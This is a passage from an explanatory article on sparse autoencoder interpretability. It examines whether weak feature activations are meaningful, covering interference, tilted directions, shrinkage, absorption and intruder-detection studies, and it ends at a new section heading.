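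Some of Linear Explanations' lead may come from SigLIP, which this version of the method used to write its descriptions and the researchers used to help rate them. When the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network, although it still did significantly better than the other three methods. The study also gives one score per neuron, so it can't show how well a description fits at each activation strength. It tested neurons rather than the features of a sparse autoencoder, for which Oikarinen and colleagues expect top examples to be a better guide because these features are less polysemantic.

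Strong activations influence a correlation more than weak ones, even when every activation is included. For a feature as sparse as the lighthouse feature, a score based on the whole dataset can therefore be higher for a description that covers only the strong activations. If each activation across the feature's million tokens is treated as the midpoint of its band, a description that matches all 1,000 active tokens and no others has a correlation of about 0.69 with the activations. A description that matches only the 100 tokens above 4 has a correlation of about 0.78, even though it misses nine-tenths of the active tokens.

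### When top examples suggest the wrong concept

Descriptions based on top examples can be wrong about what a direction represents, as well as too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

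To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. For directions chosen at random, both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself stands for anything.

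Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers. The sentences furthest along a direction may therefore be close neighbours that share a theme, whatever the direction means. Sets of sentences in which annotators found a pattern tended to look more like groups of neighbours than sets in which they found none. Different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activity, so the sentences at the far end, and their theme, change with the dataset. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since some annotators reported far more than others.

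This could make strong activations look clearer than weak ones even for a meaningless direction. Most sentences have middling values in any given direction and can differ in every other way, so a sample of them is less likely to consist of neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated only the top ten sentences in each set, so they didn't test this. But they found that the top ten activations from two datasets covered overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top example from one dataset was weaker than every top example from the other. Annotators found patterns in most sets, so many of the weaker sets probably looked coherent too. So an example's place at the edge of its dataset may matter more than the size of its activation.

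The results differed when the researchers looked at the whole range of activations. They divided each dataset into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. A few of BERT's directions seem to have a stable relationship with certain words, but many more relationships hold only within one kind of text.

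It isn't clear how far this applies to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to find useful directions. Paulo and colleagues also described and scored features from an autoencoder with random weights. The median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, far below those of trained features and only slightly above those of random descriptions. A random direction can seem interpretable to someone who looks only at its top examples, but it seems much less so when a description has to predict where the feature is active across all ten deciles.

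### What the choice of examples cannot explain

A description can't bias a test that doesn't use one, such as intruder detection. The judge only has to find the text that doesn't belong, so any fall in accuracy at weak activations must have another cause. The BERT results still matter here, because the other four texts could share a theme that has little to do with the feature. That would affect how coherent the examples look rather than how well anyone described them.

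The choice of examples also doesn't easily explain the Arabic script result, because a fixed program checked them. Researchers chose Arabic as the concept, possibly because it fitted the strongest activations, and a different concept might have fitted the weak ones better. But the feature had more mismatches at weak activations than the corresponding feature in a second network. The concept and the program were the same for both, so the description can't have caused the extra mismatches.

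## Interference between features and errors of the autoencoder

Since the description didn't cause the Arabic feature's extra mismatches, they must come from the network or the autoencoder. The network may store other concepts in directions that overlap with the Arabic one, and this interference could make the feature activate weakly on text without Arabic. Or the autoencoder may have learned a slightly wrong direction or a threshold that is too low. A better autoencoder would correct the direction or the threshold, but it couldn't remove the overlaps in the network.

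### How the wrong concept produces a weak activation

Suppose the lighthouse feature's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction the network uses for harbours. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) If the harbour concept is active at 8 in a text with no lighthouse, the reading along the lighthouse direction is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the encoder's bias then subtracts 1, the lighthouse feature has an activation of 0.6. In a text with the lighthouse concept active at 8 and no harbour, the reading is 8 and the activation is 7. Sorting the texts by activation would put lighthouses at the top and harbours at the bottom, even though the network represents the two concepts equally strongly.

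In general, the reading for feature $i$ is

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,z_j$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, at length one, and $z_i$ is how strongly its concept is active in the network. The sum is the interference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses this equation to show that false readings remain even when every learned direction is exactly right. They would all disappear if the directions were at right angles to each other, but that is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions.

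The contributions can add up or cancel. Three concepts like the harbour one, all active at 8, would give a reading of 4.8 and an activation of 3.8, so interference isn't always weak. A negative cosine lowers the reading. If the harbour direction had a cosine of −0.2 with the lighthouse direction, a text with the lighthouse concept active at 2 and the harbour concept at 8 would give a reading of only 0.4, and the bias would turn the feature off.

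*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested whether interference turns features off in this way. It looked at features that are active on a prompt but missing on a more specific version of it. When the researchers pushed the network's activity along the directions of other features, some active features dropped out, but not often enough to explain the losses on real prompts. The experiment supports interference as one cause of missing activations. It didn't measure false activations.

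An autoencoder can cancel some interference because its encoder doesn't have to use the same direction as its decoder. If the encoder subtracts 0.2 times the harbour direction from the lighthouse direction, a harbour gives a reading of zero and a lighthouse active at 8 still gives 7.68. However, with more features than dimensions, the encoder can't cancel every overlap at once.

There is some direct evidence that interference persists in trained networks themselves. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates how strongly each token, position and feature in a one-layer model pushes each possible next token up or down. The strongest direct push from the token "IN" is towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This push worsens the model's prediction when it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the effects of other parts of the model outweigh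 it. The study attributes such connections to the short list of numbers through which all the model's parts must pass information.

These are false connections between parts of the network, not false weak activations of a feature. The same study also describes a feature that is strongly active on line breaks and much more weakly active on some other blank spaces. Its effects on the output favour both, so the weak activations look like part of what the feature does, and it would be a mistake to assume they were interference just because they were weak.

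### Why false activations outnumber true ones for rare concepts

The rarity of a concept lowers specificity, as it did for Arabic script, and it does so much more at weak readings than at strong ones. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a concept is present on 0.1% of tokens. Where it is absent, the feature's reading follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Where it is present, the reading follows a bell curve with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the concept is present at a reading of $r$ is

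$$P(\text{present}\mid r)=\frac{0.001\,\phi(r-5)}{0.001\,\phi(r-5)+0.999\,\phi(r)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a concept present on 10% of tokens.

| Reading | Chance the concept is present, if on 0.1% of tokens | Same, if on 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 58% |
| 4 | 64% | 99.5% |
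| 5 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A reading of 3 is about 12 times as likely on a token with the concept as on one without it. But for the rarer concept, tokens without it are 999 times as common, so nearly all readings of 3 come from those tokens. A reading of 5 is about 268,000 times as likely on a token with the concept, which is large enough that nearly all such readings are correct even for the rarer concept.

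If the encoder's bias subtracts 3, the feature is off for all readings below 3. In a million tokens, its activation would be between 0 and 1 on about 1,450 tokens, and 136 of those (9%) would have the concept. Its activation would be above 1 on about 873 tokens, and 841 of those (96%) would have the concept. This decline in specificity at weak activations resembles the one for Arabic script, which is about as rare. The direction in the illustration is perfect and the noise is the same on every token, so a steep decline doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder has made an error.

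The noise in the illustration is about as large as in one realistic simulation. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activity from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts have average strengths of 4 to 5, and the activity has an average length of 28, chosen to match a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Readings of this activity along a random direction have a standard deviation of about 28/√768, or 1.0.

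The bell curve is a reasonable guess when many small overlaps contribute, since a sum of many sparse variables looks increasingly like a bell curve, as Elhage and colleagues point out in their work on toy models. When one strong overlap dominates, as with the harbours, the guess is poor, and the false activations would share a theme of their own. If related concepts tend to have overlapping directions, interference would also fall mostly on related text. The other bridges that weakly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature could be interference of this kind, and reading the examples would not rule that out.

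### Slightly wrong directions

Bricken and colleagues suspected that their features were at a slight angle to the directions the network uses. Such an error would distort weak activations much more than strong ones. Suppose the learned direction for lighthouses is 10 degrees off, tilted towards an unrelated concept whose direction is perpendicular to the true one. When the lighthouse concept is active at 8, the reading is 8 × cos 10°, or 7.9, which is almost unchanged. When the unrelated concept is active at 8, the reading should be 0, but it is 8 × sin 10°, or 1.4. After subtracting a bias of 1, the true activation is 6.9 and the false one is 0.4. The top-activating examples would therefore look the same as they would with a perfect direction.

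An autoencoder can learn a tilted direction when its limit on active features is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained small autoencoders on artificial data in which some concepts tended to occur together and others tended to occur apart. When the limit was too low, the autoencoder mixed correlated concepts into each other's directions, with a positive sign if they tended to occur together and a negative sign if they tended to occur apart. This happened even when all the true directions were at right angles, so interference can't have been the cause. Adding small overlaps made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

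If lighthouses and harbours often appear in the same text, this kind of training would tilt the lighthouse direction towards harbours, and a harbour without a lighthouse would then activate the feature weakly. This would look the same as the interference in the first example, even though the network itself represents the two concepts separately. Researchers can distinguish the two causes directly only if they know the true directions, which so far is possible only in artificial data. In real networks, they can check less directly, for example by testing whether the same weak activations appear in autoencoders trained from different starting points.

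### Why training leaves small mistakes in place

The training loss penalizes small false activations only slightly. If the rest of the reconstruction is right, a false activation of size $a$ adds $a$ times the feature's direction to the output. Since the direction has length one, this increases the squared error by $a^2$. The false activation of 0.6 on the harbour text adds 0.36, while missing a lighthouse activation of 8 would add 64, about 178 times as much.

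The sparsity penalty adds a further $\lambda a$ to the cost of the false activation. For activations smaller than $\lambda$, this is more than the squared error, so the penalty does most of the work of pushing small activations to zero. It also affects true activations. Suppose a concept is present at strength $g$ and its direction is at right angles to the others. The autoencoder gets the lowest loss from the activation $a$ that minimises

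$$(g-a)^2+\lambda a$$

The activation is $a = g - \lambda/2$, or zero if $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept at 8 gets an activation of 7.5, one at 1 gets 0.5, and one at 0.4 gets none. This effect, called shrinkage, subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak activations lose a much larger fraction of their size than strong ones, and the weakest disappear.

Shrinkage alone can't explain why weak activations are less specific. Subtracting the same amount from every activation doesn't change how true and false activations rank against each other. Shrinkage does move true activations into weaker bands and remove the weakest of them, so the feature sometimes fails to activate on a concept that is faintly present.

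The penalty doesn't remove all the false activations either, because the encoder applies one bias to every token. In the harbour example, raising the bias from 1 to 1.6 would remove the false activation but would also reduce the true one from 7 to 6.4, when the strength of the concept is 8. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, that harbour texts and lighthouse texts are equally common, and that only the bias can change. The total loss on one text of each kind, for a bias of $b$ between 0 and 1.6, is

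$$\big[b^2+(8-b)\big]+\big[(1.6-b)^2+(1.6-b)\big]$$

The first bracket is for the lighthouse text and the second is for the harbour text. The loss is lowest at $b = 1.3$, which leaves a false activation of 0.3. So a fully trained autoencoder can still have false weak activations, because removing them would increase the loss on the true activations by more than it reduced the loss on the false ones.

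The encoder could do better by also multiplying its readings. If lighthouses were always active at 8, the right multiplier and bias would remove the harbour and keep the lighthouse at 7.5. But real concepts vary in strength, and a multiplier that suits a strength of 8 is wrong for 3. JumpReLU, a newer design, avoids this compromise by setting activations below a threshold to zero without reducing those above it.

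Autoencoders that fix the number of active features have no penalty and so avoid this shrinkage, but they can create weak activations in another way. If 32 features must be active but the concepts for only 20 are present, the other 12 places go to the features with the next-highest readings.

A false activation can even reduce the loss by filling in something the other features missed. Real autoencoders leave plenty of room for this because their reconstructions are far from complete. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an extreme case in autoencoders that choose features one at a time. At each step, these autoencoders pick the feature that best matches the remaining activity and subtract its contribution. They reconstructed the artificial activity well by exploiting the overlaps between concepts, but they did not learn the true concepts. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence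 that the activations are correct.

If marginal activations are less reliable, letting more features be active at each token should lower specificity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, which studied features for the first letter of a word using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Autoencoders with few active features per token tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, and those with many had the reverse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off in their artificial data, where they knew exactly which concepts were present. Both studies compared different autoencoders and counted every nonzero activation equally. Their results fit the idea that the added activations are weak and often false, but neither study showed that directly.

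### Weak activations where the concept is fully present

The encoder can subtract one direction from another to cancel interference, but this can also suppress true activations. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a simple classifier trained on the model's activity could tell that it began with S. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. Turning this feature off made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction. They call it absorption when a specific feature replaces a more general one in this way.

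Absorption occurs because it makes the activations sparser. Take two concepts at right angles, a general one $f_1$ and a specific one $f_2$ that never occurs without it. The encoder for the general feature measures $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the specific feature's direction in the decoder is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the general feature has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the specific one has an activation of 1. The decoder produces

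$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2$$

This is exact for any $\delta$, but the total activation is $2-\delta$, so the penalty shrinks as absorption increases. Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature's direction grow longer than one in this proof. If its length is fixed at one, as in the autoencoders described earlier, full absorption gives a total of √2, or about 1.4, which is still less than 2.

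The most relevant result for weak activations is partial absorption. In a toy experiment with four concepts at right angles, the researchers let the strength of the general concept vary a little around 1. These are some of the resulting activations:

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | Activation of general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
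| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the specific concept is present, the general feature loses about 0.78 of its activation. The remaining activation corrects for changes in the strength of the general concept, which the specific feature can't do alone. In a second experiment, where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation was 0.67 when both concepts were present and 1.00 when only the general concept was present.

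These weak activations are correct, since the general concept is fully present. Partial absorption therefore raises specificity at weak activations, so it can't explain why specificity falls there. It can still make weak examples harder to interpret, because they would come disproportionately from a few special cases. If the "starts with S" feature were weakly active on "short", "small" and "seven", a reader might look for a theme in those words and miss the letter they share.

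Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. But their measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely off. It excludes partial absorption, so the share of weak activations in real models that come from it is unknown.

### Are weak activations just noise?

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that a weak activation probably means the feature hasn't detected anything. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with a lookup table that supplies a basic reconstruction of each token so that the features can represent other things. They found that the weaker a feature's activation was, the lower the cosine tended to be between the input and the feature's encoder direction. They advise ignoring activations below some minimum when evaluating features.

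Much of this correlation follows from how an encoder works. A feature's reading is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the input and the encoder direction, so a low cosine will usually give a weak activation. The cosine can be low even when the concept is present. If 30 concepts whose directions are at right angles are all active at the same strength, the input has a cosine of only 1/√30, or about 0.18, with each of them. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't check whether the concepts were present in the inputs with weak activations, so their analysis can't distinguish false activations from weak true ones.

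Their analysis of dead features, whose encoder directions had hardly moved away from their decoder directions during training, gives a better indication of the noise level. The activations of these features formed a bell curve around zero. Nearly all of the features had a maximum activation below 3, and their examples were often hard to interpret. If directions that represent nothing in particular can have activations of 2 in this network, an activation of 2 on a trained feature is weak evidence that its concept is present. However, the trained features have different directions and biases, so the same cutoff may not suit them.

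An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggests that small activations can also carry information the network needs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing their activation function. The new function multiplies each value by its softmax, so large values suppress small ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It therefore shrinks the values of a concept spread evenly over many neurons but leaves a concept on a single neuron nearly unchanged.

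This made neurons look more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. To recover the lost performance, the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales each list of activations to a standard spread. Dividing every activation in the list by ten doesn't change the result, so this step can restore a concept that the new function had made small across all the neurons. The researchers concluded that the models were probably still using superposition, with some features hidden in small activations.

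To check this, they looked at examples from a range of activation strengths, before and after the normalisation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, more examples failed to fit the interpretation after the normalisation, especially at weak activations. One researcher then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. Unrelated examples were much more common at weak activations after the normalisation than before. He sorted them informally and knew which came from before the normalisation and which from after, but the group thought the difference was too striking to be a result of bias.

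This evidence is about neurons in a network with an unusual design, and the detailed count covers only one of them. It doesn't show that the weak activations of autoencoder features contain hidden concepts, especially since an autoencoder can give a concept its own direction instead of spreading it over many neurons. But an autoencoder with too few features will leave some concepts without their own direction, and the activity of those concepts may then appear as weak activations of other features. These activations wouldn't match the features' descriptions, even though they came from activity the network was using.

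## Whether activation strength expresses degree or confidence

A weak activation isn't necessarily a mistake. The network may represent something faintly, in which case the size of the activation may be meaningful. Templeton and colleagues suggested that it could reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text is. A feature might also represent a broader concept at weak activations than at strong ones, or a different concept altogether.

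### Texts that would tell the readings apart

All of these readings predict that "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" will strongly activate a feature for the bridge. They make different predictions for the sentences in this table, which assumes the broader concept is San Francisco landmarks.

| Sentence | If strength expresses confidence | If strength expresses how central the example is | If weak activations stand for a broader concept |
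|---|---|---|---|
| "We could just see the bridge through the fog" | Weak | Strong or zero | Strong or zero |
| "Alcatraz closed as a prison in 1963" | Zero | Weak | Weak |
| "The Forth Road Bridge is in Scotland" | Zero | Weak | Zero |

A sentence about an unnamed bridge in fog could be about any bridge, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature should activate weakly on it if activation strength expresses confidence. If strength expresses something else, the feature should activate strongly when the model treats the bridge as the Golden Gate and not at all when it doesn't. When a sentence is clearly about a different subject, the feature should stay off if strength expresses only confidence, however similar that subject is to the Golden Gate.

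The weak activations that Templeton's group found on other landmarks and similar bridges fit the second column of predictions best, though a very broad concept such as "famous structures" would also cover them. They are harder to explain as low confidence, but they can still be explained that way, because a language model predicts what comes next and a passage about Alcatraz makes the bridge more likely to come up soon. The most direct test would compare clear mentions of other landmarks with ambiguous mentions of the bridge, but the group didn't report one.

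Strength can be evidence for a researcher without expressing the model's confidence. In the earlier illustration of interference, the chance that the concept was present rose with the reading only because noise seldom produced high readings. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to decide how much to suppress a feature. It estimates how activations are distributed for different concepts and calculates probabilities from those distributions. The paper reports that this method removes a concept effectively with few side effects. The method could work equally well whether the model uses strength to express confidence or weak activations are just noisier.

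Activation strength also seems to be a poor measure of how much a text is about the concept. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages from 0 to 10 for their relevance to the concepts of four features that Templeton and colleagues had studied. Too few passages concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to be useful, but the other three features were mostly inactive even on passages with high ratings. A passage about Angkor Wat got 9 for tourist attractions and one about the growth of nerve fibres got 10 for brain sciences, yet the corresponding features had zero activation on every token.

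Other features were sometimes active where these were inactive. For example, one was active near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature was inactive. So if a feature's activation strength expresses degree, it is probably the degree of something narrower than the feature's description. A researcher who compared activations with ratings for "brain sciences" could find a poor match even if the feature tracked its narrower concept perfectly.

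There is some evidence from neurons that different levels of activation can go with different concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a neuron's activations for each concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts have different means. It therefore assigns a concept to a range of activations rather than to the whole neuron:

$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

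Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on texts with the concept, and $\tau$ sets the width of the range. With $\tau = 2$, a concept with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a range of 1 to 3, and one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 has a range of 4 to 8. Because many neurons are polysemantic, the result shows that strength can distinguish concepts, but not how often it does so in autoencoder features.

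### Intruder detection at each level of strength

In Paulo and Belrose's intruder detection test, four of the five texts activate a feature and one doesn't. They ran the test on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each of four layers.

Each text was 32 tokens long. The researchers marked the tokens on which the feature was active and marked a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the intruder couldn't be identified by a lack of marks. They also chose intruders that activated other features.

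The human judges were the researchers themselves. They tested 56 features, usually with 10 to 20 sets of texts for each, without knowing which decile the examples came from. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest deciles, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

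Language models can rank features similarly to humans, but the choice of model matters. Given 50 sets of texts per feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced scores that had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it was less accurate than the humans on most features. For comparison, two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller set of 40 features. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

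Accuracy was up to 20% higher for examples from the strongest decile than for those from the weakest. Accuracy was still well above chance in the weak deciles, which means many weak activations can't be pure noise. Texts that activate a feature weakly must have something in common, although this could simply be that the same kind of word is marked in each.

The decline also varied across features. Among features with an average accuracy above 80%, accuracy stayed above 75% even for the weakest examples, while most other features dropped more sharply. This is partly a result of grouping features by their average, since a feature that averages 80% and has perfect scores in its five strongest deciles must still average 60% in the other five. Even so, a feature can evidently remain clear across almost its whole range.

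### Mixing strong and weak examples

Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five texts activated the feature, and the judge, this time Llama 3.1 70B, had to pick the one from a different decile. For the lighthouse feature, the texts might be four strong examples and a weak one.

If a feature represents a single concept that is either present or absent, texts from different deciles should look alike. The judge would have to guess which of the five texts came from a different decile, and would be right about 20% of the time. If the feature instead measures a quantity, such as how hot something is, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. It should also make no difference which decile supplies four of the texts and which supplies one, because the difference in heat is the same either way.

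Neither prediction was right. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama identified the odd one out 51% of the time. When the four came from a weak decile, its accuracy was essentially never above chance, and it fell to about 13% when the odd one out was a strong example.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and monosemantic, since strong and weak examples would then be interchangeable. But the 51% is an average over features, so it doesn't quite prove this about most of them. Llama could have reached that average by always finding the weak text for 39% of features and guessing for the rest. If it found the weak text only 78% of the time when it wasn't guessing, which is how accurate people were for strong examples in the easier test, it would have had to do so for 53% of features.

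Interference could also produce the 51%, even for a binary concept. If the weak text is a false activation about harbours and the other four are about lighthouses, the judge should find it easily. The result shows that strength is related to a text's content, but it doesn't show that the network uses strength to represent anything.

Four strong examples tend to share an obvious theme, so a text that fits it less well stands out. Weak examples are more varied. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature from the same small model whose top seven deciles of activation are on explanatory text inside Python programs. Its lower deciles cover a wider range of contexts, outside code. Four of its weak examples might have no clear theme, so a piece of Python wouldn't look out of place among them.

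Variety alone would lower accuracy only to chance, which is 20%, but Llama scored 13%, so it must have tended to avoid the strong example. For instance, the weak texts might concern a harbour, a ship's lamp, a watchtower and a recipe, and the strong one a lighthouse. The lighthouse has something in common with three of the others, so the recipe looks like the intruder. If Llama chose a weak text for this kind of reason in 35% of trials and guessed at random in the rest, it would find the strong one 13% of the time.

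This pattern fits the idea that strong activations mark central examples. Less central examples can differ from the centre in many directions, so they may resemble the central example more than they resemble each other. The pattern could look similar if weak activations expressed low confidence, because a clear mention of a lighthouse would be the best guide to what several ambiguous mentions have in common. It fits less well with features that represent a different but coherent concept at weak activations. For example, if the weakly activating texts were all about harbours, a text about a lighthouse should stand out from them.

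In the two versions of the test, a judge shown mostly weak examples can, on average, pick out a text that doesn't activate the feature, but not one that activates it strongly. The strong example therefore probably shares whatever the weak ones have in common. That would be surprising if weak activations were all noise or stood for an unrelated concept. But a mixture of true and false activations could produce the same result, and the averages might combine features of several kinds.

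Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs less compute, in which a small model turns each text into a list of numbers and the lists are compared for similarity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored close to 0.5 at telling most pairs of deciles apart, but between 0.64 and 0.70 for the strongest decile. They suspect that the active token differs between deciles while the text around it stays much the same. The small model's output probably depends little on which token is marked, so the test would miss most of that difference. If Paulo and Belrose are right, a person who reads weak examples mainly for their general topic could miss it too.

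### A tennis ball and a tennis court

Images can show more directly how a feature's examples change with activation strength. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies features of DINOv3, an image-recognition model. The features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input.

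They generated new images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a realistic picture step by step. At each step they pushed the picture towards a higher score for the feature. The aim was to draw images from the distribution

$$q_\beta(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely image $x$ is among natural images, $s(x)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how hard to push. With $\beta = 1$, an image that scores two points higher than another gains about 7.4 times as much weight, so raising $\beta$ favours images with higher scores while $p(x)$ keeps them realistic.

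For one feature, the images with low scores mostly showed green surfaces with painted lines, like a tennis court, and often no visible ball. As the score increased, a tennis ball appeared and became prominent. Images with high scores always included the ball, though their surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call this a tennis ball feature and might count a court without a ball as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues argue that extreme activations can overemphasise one part of what a feature represents.

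Weak activation on an empty court looks more like a broader concept at low strength than like low confidence that a ball is present, because an empty court doesn't resemble a ball. The feature might represent tennis in general and respond most to the ball. But balls and courts often appear together, and interference or a slightly tilted direction could make a ball feature weakly active on courts. The images don't show which explanation is correct.

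Ordering images by score is also not quite the same as ordering them by activation strength. A feature has an activation at many positions in an image, and Zhou and colleagues calculated the score by adding 0.3 times the highest activation to 0.7 times the average. On a grid of 100 positions, a ball with an activation of 20 at one position and zero elsewhere would score 6.14, while a court with an activation of 7 at every position would score 7. The example also covers a single feature, which Zhou and colleagues present as an illustration, and the images at different strengths are generated ones rather than photographs from a dataset.

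### Whether a feature has one meaning at every strength

All this assumes that a feature stands for one fixed thing. A researcher at Google DeepMind disputed that in a 2024 essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis, arguing that a feature means whatever the rest of the network uses it for, and that this could vary between contexts. The essay's example is a set of features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of them looked more specialised in their top-activating examples, but the part of the network under study used them for the general distinction between singular and plural.

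If this is right, a description based on the top examples can be too narrow, and the weaker activations can be a better guide to what the feature does. The essay mentions this example only briefly and gives no measurements, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

Chris Olah of Anthropic had taken the opposite view shortly before, in the same set of updates as the relevance ratings. He defined a linear representation as one where making a feature's activity larger or smaller changes only its intensity, and a change of meaning requires a change of direction. This would rule out a feature that stands for tennis courts at 2 and tennis balls at 10. But Olah offered this as a definition rather than an experimental result, and said he wasn't confident that it would last.

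The two views may be easier to reconcile than they seem, because an autoencoder feature's activation combines direction and intensity in one number. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced directions around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, and that one feature's direction is Tuesday's. If Monday is present at an intensity of 10, the feature's activation is 10 × cos 51.4°, or about 6.2. An activation of 6.2 could therefore mean either Tuesday at an intensity of 6.2 or Monday at an intensity of 10, even though each direction has one fixed meaning.

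Olah's note allows for this kind of arrangement, in which a feature occupies several dimensions and nearby directions have related meanings. The arrangement would also explain why weak examples often look related to strong ones without being weaker versions of them. A researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases from the activation alone, but could do so by looking at the rest of the activity, which would point towards Monday in one and Tuesday in the other.

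### Removing activation strength altogether

Quirke and colleagues trained autoencoders and transcoders in which every activation is either 0 or 1, so features can't have weak activations. If activation strength carries no useful information, these binary versions should reconstruct the network's activity about as well as ordinary ones.

They explained less of the variance in the activity, and replacing part of the model with their output harmed its predictions more. Strength therefore carries information that helps to rebuild the activity. That information may not be anything like degree or confidence, though, since the decoder has to add the right amount of each direction whatever that amount represents.

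The effect on interpretability was mixed. The average binary feature scored better on how well a written description identified where it was active. But the binary versions had more features that were active extremely often, and these tended to be hard to interpret. One was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Weighting features by how often they were active removed the binary versions' advantage in SmolLM2 135M, where ordinary features then often scored slightly higher. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, binary features stayed ahead after weighting, at 0.80 to 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 to 0.67 on detection.

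Quirke and colleagues suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the information usually found in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. If they're right, an autoencoder would lose useful information by dropping weak activations. But a binary transcoder learns a different set of features, so the experiment can't show what the weak activations of an existing feature mean.

Knowing that a feature is on, without knowing how strongly, may often be enough to tell whether a concept is present. The researchers tested how well simple classifiers could recognise concepts using only a few features. They write that the binary transcoders did worse than ordinary ones before extra training, but in their reported scores the binary ones are ahead in three of the four layers, for example by 66.9% to 60.3% in the tenth. After extra training, the binary transcoders were ahead in the same three layers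 and behind in the first.

They suggest that future autoencoders could mix the two kinds of feature, since some concepts are naturally on or off and others vary continuously. A character either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't, so a weak activation of an Arabic feature has no obvious degree to express. Anger does vary by degree, so a weak activation of an anger feature might accurately represent a mildly angry sentence.

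## How softmax makes small activations count for little

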